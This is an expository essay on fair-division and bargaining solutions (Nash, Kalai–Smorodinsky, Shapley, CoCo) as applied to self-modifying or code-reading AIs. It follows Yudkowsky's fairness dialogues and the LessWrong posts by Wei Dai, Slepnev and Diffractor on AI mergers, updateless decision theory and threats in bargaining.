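# Is fairness arbitrary? Wei Dai and the choice of a bargaining solution between agents

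## The question and the posts that raised it

When two agents can both gain from a deal, there are usually many deals that would benefit both, and each agent prefers different ones. If a seller would accept 300,000 for a house and a buyer would pay 350,000, both gain from any price in between, but those limits don't determine which price they should settle on. Game theorists have proposed several rules for picking one deal, and different rules can pick different deals. Economists and moral philosophers have long asked whether anything beyond convention or taste makes one of these rules the fair one. From 2008 on, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and others debated this question for AIs that can read another AI's code or rewrite their own.

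Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the question in a July 2008 dialogue, "The Bedrock of Fairness". Three strangers, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire, find a blueberry pie in a forest clearing. All three want to divide it fairly, which Yancy takes to mean a third each. Zaire, who is hungry, thinks that hunger makes it fair to take half and leave the others a quarter each.

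Xannon tries to settle the dispute fairly by averaging the three proposals. Two proposals for equal thirds and one giving Zaire half average to 11/36 each for Xannon and Yancy and 14/36 for Zaire. Zaire objects that there are only two theories of fairness here, and that one shouldn't count double just because two people hold it. Yancy objects that the equal split already took Zaire's wishes into account, and that averaging rewards people for asking for more. Yancy is right that averaging rewards larger demands. If Zaire had demanded the whole pie, the average would have given Zaire 5/9 of it, more than the half Zaire originally wanted.

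Yancy also denies that agreement makes a division fair. If a society raised everyone to believe men should get twice as much pie as women, nobody would dispute the split, but Yancy would still call it unfair. Xannon cannot see where the unfairness would be if nobody objects. Zaire thinks "fair" is a word people use to get more pie.

Yudkowsky published the follow-up, "Is Fairness Arbitrary?", on 14 August 2008. He had meant Zaire as a foil and was surprised that some readers took Zaire's side. So he returned to Dennis, a cruder character from an early draft, who demands the whole pie and the right to decide what counts as fair.

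Yudkowsky first distinguishes a fair division from one that everybody must admit is fair. Dennis can always refuse to admit anything, so if fairness required his assent, one stubborn person could abolish it. Yudkowsky then considers defining "fair" as "what everyone agrees is fair". Under that definition, agreeing that a division is fair would only mean agreeing that everyone agrees it is fair, so the definition is circular and includes nothing about how the pie is divided. Yudkowsky compares it to the sentence "This sentence is true", which is about nothing outside itself and so is neither true nor false.

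One reader objected that we could define "red" as whatever everyone agrees is red, and that this would work well enough in daily use. It would, but only because people who call things red are already responding to some property of those things. The definition of fairness gives people no such property to respond to.

Yudkowsky suggests that fairness might consist of concern for what the other agents want and symmetry in how one treats them. This still leaves room for listening to people who disagree. If an honest person who means the same thing by multiplication tells you that you got 19 × 103 wrong, you check your working because you want the right product. A sincere disagreement about fairness deserves attention for the same reason. Other people's opinions can be evidence about what is fair, even though they don't define fairness.

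Sometimes, though, listening to someone is a favour to them. People who can't agree on a division may have to negotiate a procedure for settling it, and it would be unfair for one of them to dictate that procedure. But whoever makes a concession here expects one in return. If Dennis's only argument is that he wants the whole pie, then letting him decide would repeat the original unfairness at the level of procedure. Yudkowsky concludes that giving Dennis everything isn't fair at any level of the argument. The others can give him 1/N of the pie, where N is the number of people, and even impose this on him, without treating him unfairly. The post defers the question of whether they ought to be fair at all.

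This refutes Dennis's position but does much less against Zaire's. Zaire accepts that the others have claims and thinks only that hunger adds to a person's claim.

Commenters responded to this gap by proposing other rules: shares in proportion to body weight or metabolic rate, equal opportunities, and shares according to need, which one reader's sister had used as a teacher in a special education school. A commenter who knew mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for auctions and allocations, proposed equal utility. Under this rule, the people who want the goods most get them and pay the others until everyone has gained equally from taking part. Each of these rules treats people symmetrically in some respect, so symmetry alone isn't enough to choose between them. Another commenter was surprised to see a rule that compares one person's utility with another's, a technical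 concern that turns out to be important.

In reply, Yudkowsky granted that there are more complicated mechanisms for fair division than 1/N. He defended equal shares largely on practical grounds, because a complicated rule has many points at which people can overestimate what they deserve. Among humans, the harm from arguing may outweigh the benefit of the refinement. This reason would not apply to AIs that could introspect perfectly on complex inferences, and he wrote that he would laugh at the idea that they had to divide the pie the same way. He suggested that a more complicated mechanism might amount to equal shares of a "meta-pie", provided that it favours no party's interests over any other's. That impartiality is easiest to believe in when outsiders designed the mechanism before anyone had seen the pie.

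The reply concedes a lot, because if equal shares are a convenience for quarrelsome humans, then AIs need some other standard, and more than one mechanism favours nobody in particular. For software, even the number of agents, N, is uncertain. A reader of the original dialogue asked why Zaire doesn't split in two, collect a quarter of the pie for each half, and merge back together. That is a joke when applied to people, but a program can copy itself, and a rule that gives each agent an equal share would reward it for doing so.

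### Dai's route: trading and merging

The title "Is Fairness Arbitrary?" comes from Yudkowsky. Dai published his main post on the subject, "Fair Division of Black-Hole Negentropy", eleven months later. Dai is a computer engineer who in 1998 proposed b-money, a digital cash scheme that the bitcoin white paper later cited, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. He became interested in fairness by asking how AIs would do business with each other.

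In *trade or merge?*, posted to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) observed that two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of this but adds agency costs, the losses that arise because the people running a firm have interests of their own. Two AIs could avoid agency costs by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it) and giving it everything they own. They would need to verify the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. A society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. Minds that can't merge but can modify themselves might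 all adopt a common utility function, with a trusted third party checking that they had, though this could stall when only two blocs remain and there is no third party.

However, the agents still have to choose the weights for the average, which raises the same problem as dividing the pie. The post refers to an "agreed upon utility function" but gives no method for reaching the agreement.

Less than two months later, Dai found a problem with the averaging. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagines one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets 1 util (a unit of utility) if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favoured item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. Suppose they merge with equal weights, and the merged AI would have a 90% chance of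 success with paperclips and 88% with staples. It would choose paperclips every time. The staple AI can foresee this, so it will refuse to merge.

Tossing a coin between the two goals would suit both AIs much better. But in standard decision theory the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, so a coin toss between two goals can never be worth more than the better of them. The merged AI would expect to lose a little utility by tossing the coin. Adjusting the weights can make it indifferent between the goals, and so willing to toss the coin, but the slightest news about either goal's prospects would break the tie. The AIs could also toss the coin first and then build an AI devoted to the winner's goal. Standard theory permits this, but it would permanently lock in one side's priority.

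Differences in belief can cause the same problem as differences in goals. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each try costs a dollar, which is worth 2 utils in its best alternative use, and the contents are worth 3 utils to each AI. Each is 90% confident in its guess at the combination, but the guesses differ. Acting separately, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils from trying, so it tries. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 0.45, expect only 1.35 utils from a try, and leave the safe alone. The two AIs know this, so they won't merge. Dai concluded that the standard theory was developed as a guide for individuals, and that AIs which represent several parties may need a wider notion of rationality.

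### A bargaining problem in numbers

Dai wrote that the staple AI should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50% chance of success. Standard decision theory does not yield that figure, because what the staple AI has reason to accept depends on what it would get without the merger. Suppose that in a war the paperclip AI would win with probability 0.3, the staple AI would win with probability 0.1, and both would be ruined with probability 0.6. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a merged AI is certain to reach whichever goal it pursues. Each AI's utility is then its chance of success.

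This is a bargaining problem, which consists of a set of possible outcomes, given as utilities for each player, and a disagreement point, the utilities they get if they make no deal. Here the disagreement point is (0.3, 0.1), with the paperclip AI's utility first. A merged AI that makes paperclips with probability p and staples otherwise produces the outcome (p, 1 − p). An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome makes one player better off and none worse off. War is not Pareto-optimal, since (0.5, 0.5) is better for both AIs. All of the merged AI's lotteries are Pareto-optimal, because raising the chance of one goal lowers the chance of the other. Both AIs prefer a lottery to war as long as p is between 0.3 and 0.9, which leaves a wide range of possible deals.

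A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for every bargaining problem. Two simple rules give different outcomes for this one. Equalizing utilities gives (0.5, 0.5), while equalizing gains over the disagreement point gives (0.6, 0.4), because a deal adds 0.6 to the total and each side gets 0.3 of that. The stronger fighter gets more under the second rule, which some people will find realistic and others unfair.

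Both rules also have a technical fault, which is that their outcomes depend on the scale chosen for each agent's utilities. A utility function represents an agent's preferences among gambles, and those preferences stay the same if one multiplies all its utilities by a positive number or adds a constant. If the staple AI's programmers had assigned 10 utils to success instead of 1, it would behave exactly as before. But equal utilities would then require p = 10(1 − p), which leaves the staple AI a chance of 1/11, worse than war. Equal gains would cut its chance from 0.4 to about 0.15. A scale-invariant rule avoids this because its outcome does not change when a player's utilities are rescaled or shifted in this way. Anyone who insists on scale invariance has to give up the mechanism designer's equal utility or find a common unit for different agents' utilities.

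### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on 13 August 2009, Dai also proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory of how a single agent should choose when others can predict it. An AI using UDT treats its decision as the output of a program. It considers what would follow, everywhere that program or an equivalent one runs, from each output the program could return for a given input. It does not first discard the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. In the post's main example, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On heads it asks the AI for $100; on tails it pays the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. An AI that starts with $100 and would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one that would refuse keeps its $100 either way. An agent that sees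 heads and reasons only from there refuses, because the tails case is no longer possible. A UDT agent pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned its present circumstances. Dai made this idea more explicit in a February 2010 revision.

Dai pointed out gaps in the theory. The AI relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts not yet computed, and nobody knew how to write such a subroutine. Work on the foundations continues, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies several versions of UDT.

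### Choosing a deal and enforcing it

Agents who want to cooperate have to choose an outcome and then make sure that everyone carries it out. The prisoner's dilemma isolates the second task. Two players can each cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the symmetric version, the sensible deal is obvious, and the only difficulty is trusting the other side to keep it. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a variant in which two people each design an AI, and the AIs play the game once with their source code hidden from each other. If the designers would themselves defect, they have reason to program their AIs to defect, even as an exception to an otherwise updateless algorithm.

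The pie in the forest is the reverse case. Even if someone could enforce any division the three liked, they would be no closer to knowing which one to ask for. Dai's merger is likewise mostly a way to enforce an agreement, since the new AI will do what its makers verified it would do, with whatever weights they gave it. In the later debate on AIs that share source code, one participant complained that people kept applying old ideas to new enforcement methods and hoping that this would produce fairness.

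Dai recently explained why early AI safety researchers considered such matters urgent. He recalls that they thought decision theory had to be solved before anyone built a highly capable AI, because an AI with a flawed theory might fail to cooperate with other AIs, give in to threats from agents with whom it had no causal contact, or do badly in a commitment race. In such a race, each agent gains by binding itself before its rivals do. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it early and must decide how long to think first.

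Others have found this a strange priority, arguing that a self-improving AI could notice and repair the flaws in its decision theory. Yudkowsky replied in a 2018 discussion that self-improvement would not fix some flaws. An agent that cares only about the physical effects of its acts can lose nearly all the gains from a deal to a rival that predictably refuses any offer below $9.99 out of $10, and so can the successors it builds. Dai worries more about subtler mistakes. For example, an AI might simulate another agent for too long before bargaining with it, which would give that agent a reason to commit to accepting only deals in its own favour.

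## Solutions derived from axioms: Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Shapley

One way to argue that the choice of a bargaining solution isn't a matter of taste is to list axioms, properties that any acceptable rule should have, and prove that only one rule has them all. The best-known argument of this kind is in Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950).

### Nash's rule

Nash considered two players who can agree on any deal or on a lottery between deals. In modern terms, the axioms are:

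- The chosen outcome is Pareto-optimal.
- If exchanging the players leaves the set of possible outcomes unchanged, both players gain equally (symmetry).
- The rule is scale-invariant.
- If some outcomes become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the rule still chooses it (independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short).

Only the Nash solution satisfies all four axioms. It picks the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the players' utilities from a deal and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities without one.

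To prove this, we can shift the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0), and rescale them so that the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No possible outcome then has utilities that add to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and (1, 1) that gave it a small enough probability would have a product above 1. The set of outcomes therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the players and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If every point in the square were possible, the rule would have to choose (1, 1) by symmetry and Pareto-optimality. Cutting the square back to the original set removes only outcomes that the rule did not choose, so by independence it still chooses (1, 1).

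For the paperclip and staple AIs, whose war gives them (0.3, 0.1), the product is (p − 0.3)(0.9 − p), which is largest at p = 0.6, the same deal that equal gains produced. But if the staple AI's programmers assign 10 utils to success instead of 1, the product is ten times larger at every p, so p stays at 0.6.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap possessions without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 utils and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. This doesn't mean that Bill does better than Jack, because both utility scales are arbitrary. If they also had money and valued it equally, Bill would keep the ball, which raises the total gain from 17 to 18, and pay Jack enough that each gains 9.

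The outcome a bargaining solution picks depends on which deals count as possible. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes tokens that Alice and Bob can exchange for money at different rates. Suppose there are 100 tokens, each worth $2 to Alice and $1 to Bob. If they can only split the tokens, the Nash solution gives them 50 each, so Alice gets $100 and Bob gets $50. If Alice can take all the tokens and pay Bob $100, they can have $100 each.

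Nash described symmetry as expressing equal bargaining skill, which is an assumption about the players and doesn't imply that they deserve equal treatment. The equal split comes entirely from this axiom. Without it, the other axioms allow a family of rules that raise each player's gain to some power and maximize the product. With powers of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the first player gets $70 out of $100. The powers can be interpreted as bargaining strength, and some choice of powers will justify any division of the $100.

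### Options that nobody would choose

Independence is the most disputed of the axioms. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it and derived a different rule. Under their rule, each player receives the same fraction of the most that player could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point, and that fraction is as large as possible.

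Suppose Alice gets x and Bob gets y, both get 0 if they make no deal, and they can reach any outcome with x + y ≤ 100 and y ≤ 50. The Nash solution is (50, 50), which maximizes the product xy. Alice's maximum gain is 100 and Bob's is 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice twice as much as Bob. The result is about (66.7, 33.3), with each getting two thirds of their own maximum.

Without the cap on Bob's utility, both rules would give (50, 50). The cap removes only outcomes that would not have been picked out by either rule, but under Kalai–Smorodinsky it reduces Bob's share by a third.

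Nash defends independence by arguing that two rational people who would agree on (50, 50) with every option open should also be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the options they won't use. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, the forum where Dai posted, finds the axiom baffling, because you can bargain by offering to give up options that favour you if the other side does the same. With the cap in place, Bob has no such options to give up. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) similarly objects that removing options can shift bargaining power, and that independence prevents a solution from reflecting the shift.

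I think both arguments are right about different questions.

An arbitrator who ranks outcomes by fairness and picks the best one has no reason to change the choice when a lower-ranked outcome becomes unavailable. But someone predicting how a negotiation will end may need to revise the prediction, because the lost outcome may have given one side leverage.

Intuitions about examples can also mislead when the story changes the disagreement point. Suppose Alice and Bob each walk past 50 coins, and Alice could collect Bob's too if he left them there. The numbers match the capped example, but here each player can be sure of 50 without a deal. The disagreement point is therefore (50, 50), which leaves nothing to bargain over, and Kalai–Smorodinsky lets Bob keep his coins, as Nash does. So Kalai–Smorodinsky doesn't imply what seems absurd in this story, that Bob should hand over a third of his coins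 because Alice could have taken them. The two rules disagree only if Alice and Bob need each other to get anything at all.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement axiom is monotonicity. If Alice's maximum stays the same, and the most Bob could get rises or stays the same for every amount Alice might get, then Bob should not end up with less. The Nash solution violates this. Suppose the possible outcomes are (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) and no deal at (0, 0), together with all lotteries between them. Both solutions choose (75, 75). Now add the outcome (100, 70). The most Bob could get is at least as high as before for every amount Alice might get, but the Nash solution moves to (100, 70) and Bob loses 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (76.9, 76.9), so both players gain.

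The equal-gains rule satisfies both independence and monotonicity, but it fails scale invariance, as it did for the staple AI. In the capped example it gives (50, 50). If we double Bob's numbers, the limits become x + y/2 ≤ 100 and y ≤ 100, and the rule gives each agent 66.7, which is only 33.3 on Bob's old scale. This division is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, because that rule equalizes gains after rescaling everyone's maximum gain to the same number.

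Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that, among rules that satisfy symmetry, scale invariance and a weak form of Pareto-optimality, only Nash's satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and only Kalai–Smorodinsky is monotonic. A rule with both properties must therefore give up at least one of the other three.

The parties can also bargain over which axioms to use. Nalebuff (2019) describes negotiating with a company 2,000 times larger over how to split savings of $5 million. Nalebuff writes that when two ways of framing a negotiation lead to different outcomes, each side picks the one that favours it, and does the same with axioms. Nalebuff cites van Damme (1986), in which a procedure for resolving such conflicts leads to the Nash solution. The procedure helps only if the players accept it, which is the same difficulty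 Yudkowsky's pie-sharers had with Dennis.

### Sharing a black hole

In "Fair Division of Black-Hole Negentropy", Dai asks how any number of players should share a good that they can divide freely. The good is negentropy, which is roughly the room left for entropy to grow. A civilization needs it because every useful activity produces entropy, which has to be dumped somewhere. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so players who pool their matter in one black hole can get more negentropy in total than they could separately.

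Dai's answer was the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. If the players joined the group one at a time, each could receive the amount they add to the total. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of joining.

In one commenter's example, Alice has a mass of 3 and Bob has a mass of 2, and together they produce 5² = 25. If Alice comes first, she adds 9 and Bob adds 16. If Bob comes first, he adds 4 and Alice adds 21. The averages are 15 for Alice and 10 for Bob, the same as dividing the total in proportion to mass.

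Yudkowsky thought the post extremely important. He wrote that in a company with many internal projects and no managers to divide the proceeds, every agent might think of itself as the "critical final ingredient" and claim most of the value. A unique rule for dividing the value could prevent such disputes.

A commenter then asked whether the Shapley value always matches proportional division. Dai found that it doesn't when value grows with the cube of mass. In Dai's example, Alice would produce 27 alone, Bob would produce 8 alone, and together they would produce 125. The Shapley value gives Alice 72 and Bob 53, while proportional division gives them 75 and 50. Another commenter showed that the two rules agree only when value is a linear or quadratic function of mass, and concluded that Dai had been lucky with the earlier example. Dai called the difference troubling.

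Like the case for Nash's rule, the case for the Shapley value rests on axioms. Three of them require that the whole value goes to the players, that interchangeable players get equal shares, and that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. The fourth, Additivity, requires a player's share of two projects combined to equal the sum of their shares in each. Dai found the axioms about interchangeable and useless players perfectly reasonable, but was not so sure about Additivity.

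Another derivation of the Shapley value uses the Equal Impact axiom, which Dai took from a textbook by Hervé Moulin. It requires that removing Bob change Alice's share by as much as removing Alice changes Bob's. In the cubic case, Alice's Shapley share exceeds what she could produce alone by 72 − 27 = 45, and Bob's by 53 − 8 = 45. Under proportional division, the differences are 48 and 42. Dai wasn't sure that Equal Impact was essential to fairness either.

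Dai's main doubt was that allies can gain by moving mass between themselves beforehand. If Eve, who has a mass of 1 and is allied with Alice, joins under the same cubic rule, the three produce 216. Bob's Shapley value is 74, and the allies get 142. If Alice first gives Eve a mass of 1, all three players have a mass of 2 and get 72 each. The allies now have 144, and Bob has lost 2 although nothing about him has changed. Splitting in two also increases an agent's total share, as the joke about Zaire suggested. A single agent with a mass of 4 would get 136 against Bob, but two agents with a mass of 2 each would get 144 together.

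This does not affect proportional division, since Bob gets a third of the total in every case. One commenter pointed out that if players can transfer mass freely, and a player with no mass gets nothing, then proportional division is the only possible rule. But it requires a measure of contribution, and another commenter asked whether that should be mass or negentropy. If Alice and Bob divide the 125 in proportion to what each could produce alone, Alice gets about 96 and Bob 29. Many problems have no natural measure of contribution, only a list of what each group could achieve, which is all the Shapley value requires.

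Even the list rests on the assumption that each group has a fixed value, so it leaves out cases in which a group's results depend on what outsiders do, such as competition between companies. Dai also asked why individuals should own matter, since without ownership our intuitions about a fair division would be very different.

### Where the disagreement point comes from

With two players, the Shapley value gives each what they could produce alone and splits the rest equally. If utility equals the amount received, this is the Nash solution with what each could produce alone as the disagreement point. Both rules depend on what happens without cooperation, which their axioms don't determine.

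In January 2010, Dai suggested a way for an AI to represent a group of people whose utilities have no common unit. He proposed building one AI for each person, with that person's utility function, and setting a date on which one of these AIs, picked at random, would take over the universe. Until then the AIs could negotiate, with help in enforcing their agreements. If they failed to agree, each would have an equal chance of ruling, which Dai thought gave everyone equal bargaining power.

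For the paperclip and staple AIs, the random choice gives a disagreement point of (0.5, 0.5). That is already Pareto-optimal, so they have nothing left to negotiate. With war as the disagreement point, the Nash solution was (0.6, 0.4), so the same rule gives a different result when the disagreement point changes.

One commenter doubted that powerful people would give up their advantages for an equal chance in a lottery. Dai replied that the main idea was to combine preferences through supervised bargaining, and that one could distribute bargaining power differently if equality proved impractical or immoral. This makes the proposal more flexible, but someone then has to choose the distribution.

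Threats are a more serious problem. Yudkowsky had earlier pointed out that a delegate in such a negotiation might threaten to adopt an extremely negative policy to gain leverage over the others. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100, and Alice can destroy $40 of Bob's property at no cost to herself. If she would do this when talks fail, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, −40), and the Nash solution moves from an equal split to $70 for Alice and $30 for Bob, without Alice having to carry out the threat.

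In 1950, Nash excluded threats by assuming that neither player could affect the other's well-being without consent. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to include them. The extension describes what players should expect when threats are possible, but it does not show that the result is fair.

To remedy this, Dai proposed setting the minimum of each AI's utility function at the value of the random choice. Any worse outcome would then count as equal to it, so an AI would have no reason to make concessions to avoid one. This removes the leverage, but it also makes the AI a careless representative. It would accept a deal with a 90% chance of a slight improvement and a 10% chance of disaster for the person it represents, because the disaster would count as no worse than having no deal.

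### Two later defences

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, defends the Nash solution without relying on independence. He starts from two ideals: maximizing average utility and making the worst-off person as well off as possible. Both require a common scale for different people's utilities, and Garrabrant says he has no idea how to find one. But given a disagreement point and a weight for each person, there is always some scale on which the same outcome satisfies both ideals and everyone gains equally. That outcome is the Nash solution, or a weighted version of it.

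In Nash's barter example, Bill gained 12 and Jack gained 5, so dividing Bill's utilities by 12 and Jack's by 5 rescales each gain to 1. No other swap gives a total above 2 or gives both of them more than 1. For instance, if Bill kept the ball, the gains would be about 1.17 and 0.8, so the total would fall to about 1.97 and Jack would gain less than 1.

This is a good reason to use Nash's rule as a default when nobody can compare utilities between people, which is roughly how Garrabrant presents it. It is a weaker reason to think the outcome is fair. We derive the scale from the Nash solution, so the agreement between the two ideals is not independent evidence that the scale is right. Someone who thinks Jack's needs are more urgent than Bill's can reject the scale and keep either ideal.

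Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, makes a more modest case for the Nash solution. He considers agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but might still cooperate because they reason alike. They need to arrive at the same compromise independently, and the Nash solution could be a focal point, an option that each picks because it expects the others to pick it. But with more than two players, the Nash solution can fall outside the core, which means that some group of agents could all do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating only among themselves.

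Diffractor's defence is more ambitious, since it treats several known solutions as cases of one general solution. It begins with games in which players can pay each other in money they all value equally. Suppose Alice and Bob sell hot dogs. Their best joint plan sends Alice to the beach, where she earns $200, and Bob to the airport, where he earns $50. If they competed, both would go to the beach, and Alice would earn $100 and Bob $50. The CoCo value, short for cooperation and competition, splits the $250 total equally, then moves half of the $50 difference between their competitive earnings from Bob's share to Alice's. Alice ends up with $150 and Bob with $100, so Alice pays Bob $50.

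Most bargaining problems have no such money, so Diffractor invents a currency. Near any Pareto-optimal outcome, the players can trade one's utility for another's at some rate. Diffractor uses these rates as prices to calculate the CoCo value, and looks for an outcome that the calculation returns unchanged. This outcome is the Nash solution in an ordinary bargaining problem, and the Shapley value when players can make payments and each group's output doesn't depend on outsiders. Diffractor then discovered that John Harsanyi had reached the same general solution in 1963 by extending Nash's rule to games without a fixed disagreement point.

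Two people reached the general solution from different directions, which is some evidence for it. But Kalai–Smorodinsky is not one of its special cases, so anyone who rejects independence can reject the general solution for the same reason. According to Harsanyi, the solution also need not be unique when there are more than two players. Diffractor doesn't call the result fair, and uses an invented word, "chaa", for a neutral point that aliens would probably discover too.

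The general solution also rewards threats, because it calculates shares from imagined fights in which each side tries to maximize its own utility minus the other's. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions*, Diffractor (2022) gives the example of a player who acquires an option that an opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, and who can then demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that having more actions never hurts a player. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, shows how an extra action can hurt. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If that driver gains the ability to swerve, the opponent can start demanding that they use it.

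Diffractor tentatively proposes a fix, which is to allow only disagreement points where each player does what is best for itself given what the other does, and then to split the surplus equally. But there are usually many such points, and it isn't clear how to extend the idea to larger groups. Diffractor calls the question open.

Some readers doubted that the solution needed repair. One argued that threats seem ugly because we have empathy, which belongs in the utility functions anyway, and because morality is an agreement that bargaining has already produced. Another objected that an updateless agent chooses its whole policy in advance, so it can commit to going straight whenever talks fail if that would get it a better deal. The threat is then credible even if the steering wheel still works.

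## Tests for a solution among self-modifying agents

An arbitrator can adopt a bargaining rule because its axioms look right. An AI that can rewrite itself will also consider whether it would do better by refusing the rule, or by changing itself before anyone applies it. In July 2009, LessWrong commenters raised these questions about a rule proposed by Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, and one commenter persuaded him to abandon it.

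### Slepnev's rule

In "Fairness and Geometry", Slepnev asked how AIs that know each other's source code should play games in which their positions differ. He set enforcement aside because such AIs can commit to a plan on condition that the others do, and play aggressively against any that don't. The remaining problem was to find a fair outcome for them to aim at.

Under his rule, a player's range is the difference in its utility between its best and worst Pareto-optimal outcomes. Each player's weight is 1 divided by its range, and the rule picks the outcome with the highest weighted sum of utilities. If a player doubles all its utilities, its range doubles and its weight halves, so the rule is scale-invariant.

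In one prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Each player's payoffs have a range of 3, so their weights are equal, and the rule picks mutual cooperation at (2, 2). It would do the same if one player's payoffs were human lives and the other's were paperclips, as in a version Yudkowsky devised.

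Slepnev acknowledged that the rule doesn't determine how two players should divide a dollar when they care only about the money, because every division has the same weighted sum. He acknowledged the same problem with the paperclip and staple AIs, whose chances of success always add to 1. He also had no axioms for the rule, which just sounded natural to him. A commenter later found that economists had studied a very similar rule called relative utilitarianism.

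Another commenter pointed out that these ties also make the rule unstable. Suppose the Pareto-optimal outcomes lie on a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and we add the outcome (0.95, 0.06), just above the line. Its utilities sum to 1.01, so the rule picks it and player 1 gets nearly everything. If we add (0.06, 0.95) instead, player 2 gets nearly everything. AIs whose estimates of their prospects were off by 1% could not tell which of them the rule favoured.

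The commenter suggested rescaling each player's utilities to run from 0 to 1, then choosing the Pareto-optimal outcome that gives both players the same rescaled utility. This is close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Adding either of the extra outcomes moves the chosen outcome only from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.503, 0.503).

Slepnev replied that this rule is also unstable, because a tiny change in payoffs can greatly enlarge the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes. Suppose the players can reach (1, 1) or (0, 1), of which only (1, 1) is Pareto-optimal. If the second outcome improves to (0, 1.01), both are Pareto-optimal, and the rescaled rule picks an even lottery between them, which halves player 1's expected utility for a possible gain of 0.01 to player 2.

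He wondered whether any rule avoided such jumps. In this example, the jump comes from measuring each player's utility from its worst Pareto-optimal outcome. If the players get (0, 0) without a deal and we measure from there, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves only to about (0.99, 1), and the Nash solution stays at (1, 1).

### Outside options and the core

Yudkowsky objected to the whole project. He saw no outside standpoint from which an outcome could be "good and fair", only agents maximizing their own utilities. These agents all use the same decision algorithm and know it, so they understand that their choices are correlated. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, that is enough for them to cooperate. Yudkowsky saw the open problem as how to extend this reasoning to games in which the players' positions differ.

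Dai answered that Slepnev was proposing such an algorithm. Each AI would compute an outcome that was fair to everyone using the algorithm and carry out its part. An agent that used some other algorithm would be left out of the calculation and would presumably do worse. Agents would therefore have a selfish reason to adopt the standard, without needing an outside standpoint.

But Dai noticed that Slepnev's rule doesn't always give them that reason. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose player 1 has a third move that guarantees it 2.5 and leaves player 2 with 0. The new outcome, (2.5, 0), isn't Pareto-optimal, because (3, 0) is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. So the Pareto-optimal outcomes are the same as before, and the rule still selects (2, 2). Player 1 will reject that outcome and take the guaranteed 2.5.

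Slepnev first replied that no algorithm could punish player 1 if no player had the means to do so. Dai explained that the fair outcome has to offer player 1 more than it can get by itself. Slepnev then accepted that the example defeats every rule that depends only on the Pareto-optimal outcomes, since one can always add a tempting move without changing those outcomes.

A later commenter was unsurprised, because textbook bargaining problems always include a disagreement point. If mutual defection is the original disagreement point, Dai's extra move shifts it from (1, 1) to (2.5, 0). This moves the Nash solution from (2, 2) to (2.75, 0.5), and player 1 stays. According to this commenter, fairness between two fully informed players had been solved since 1953, when Nash published his second paper.

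In that paper, Nash supported his rule with a game in which both players name a demand at the same time. They get what they asked for if the demands are compatible, and the disagreement point otherwise. Many pairs of demands are equilibria of this game, meaning neither player gains by changing only its own demand. Nash therefore made it slightly uncertain which demands were compatible, and argued that the equilibria approach his solution as the uncertainty shrinks. Ariel Rubinstein's model, in which the players take turns making offers, leads in the limit to the same outcome. In *Behavioural Economics* (2013), Vincent Crawford calls this a remarkable coincidence.

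This is good evidence about where certain kinds of bargaining end, though an agent that dislikes the result can still reject the procedure.

Dai's requirement also applies to groups, and the outcomes that meet it for every group make up the core. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the core runs from (2.5, 1) to (3, 0). It excludes (2, 2) but still contains more than one outcome.

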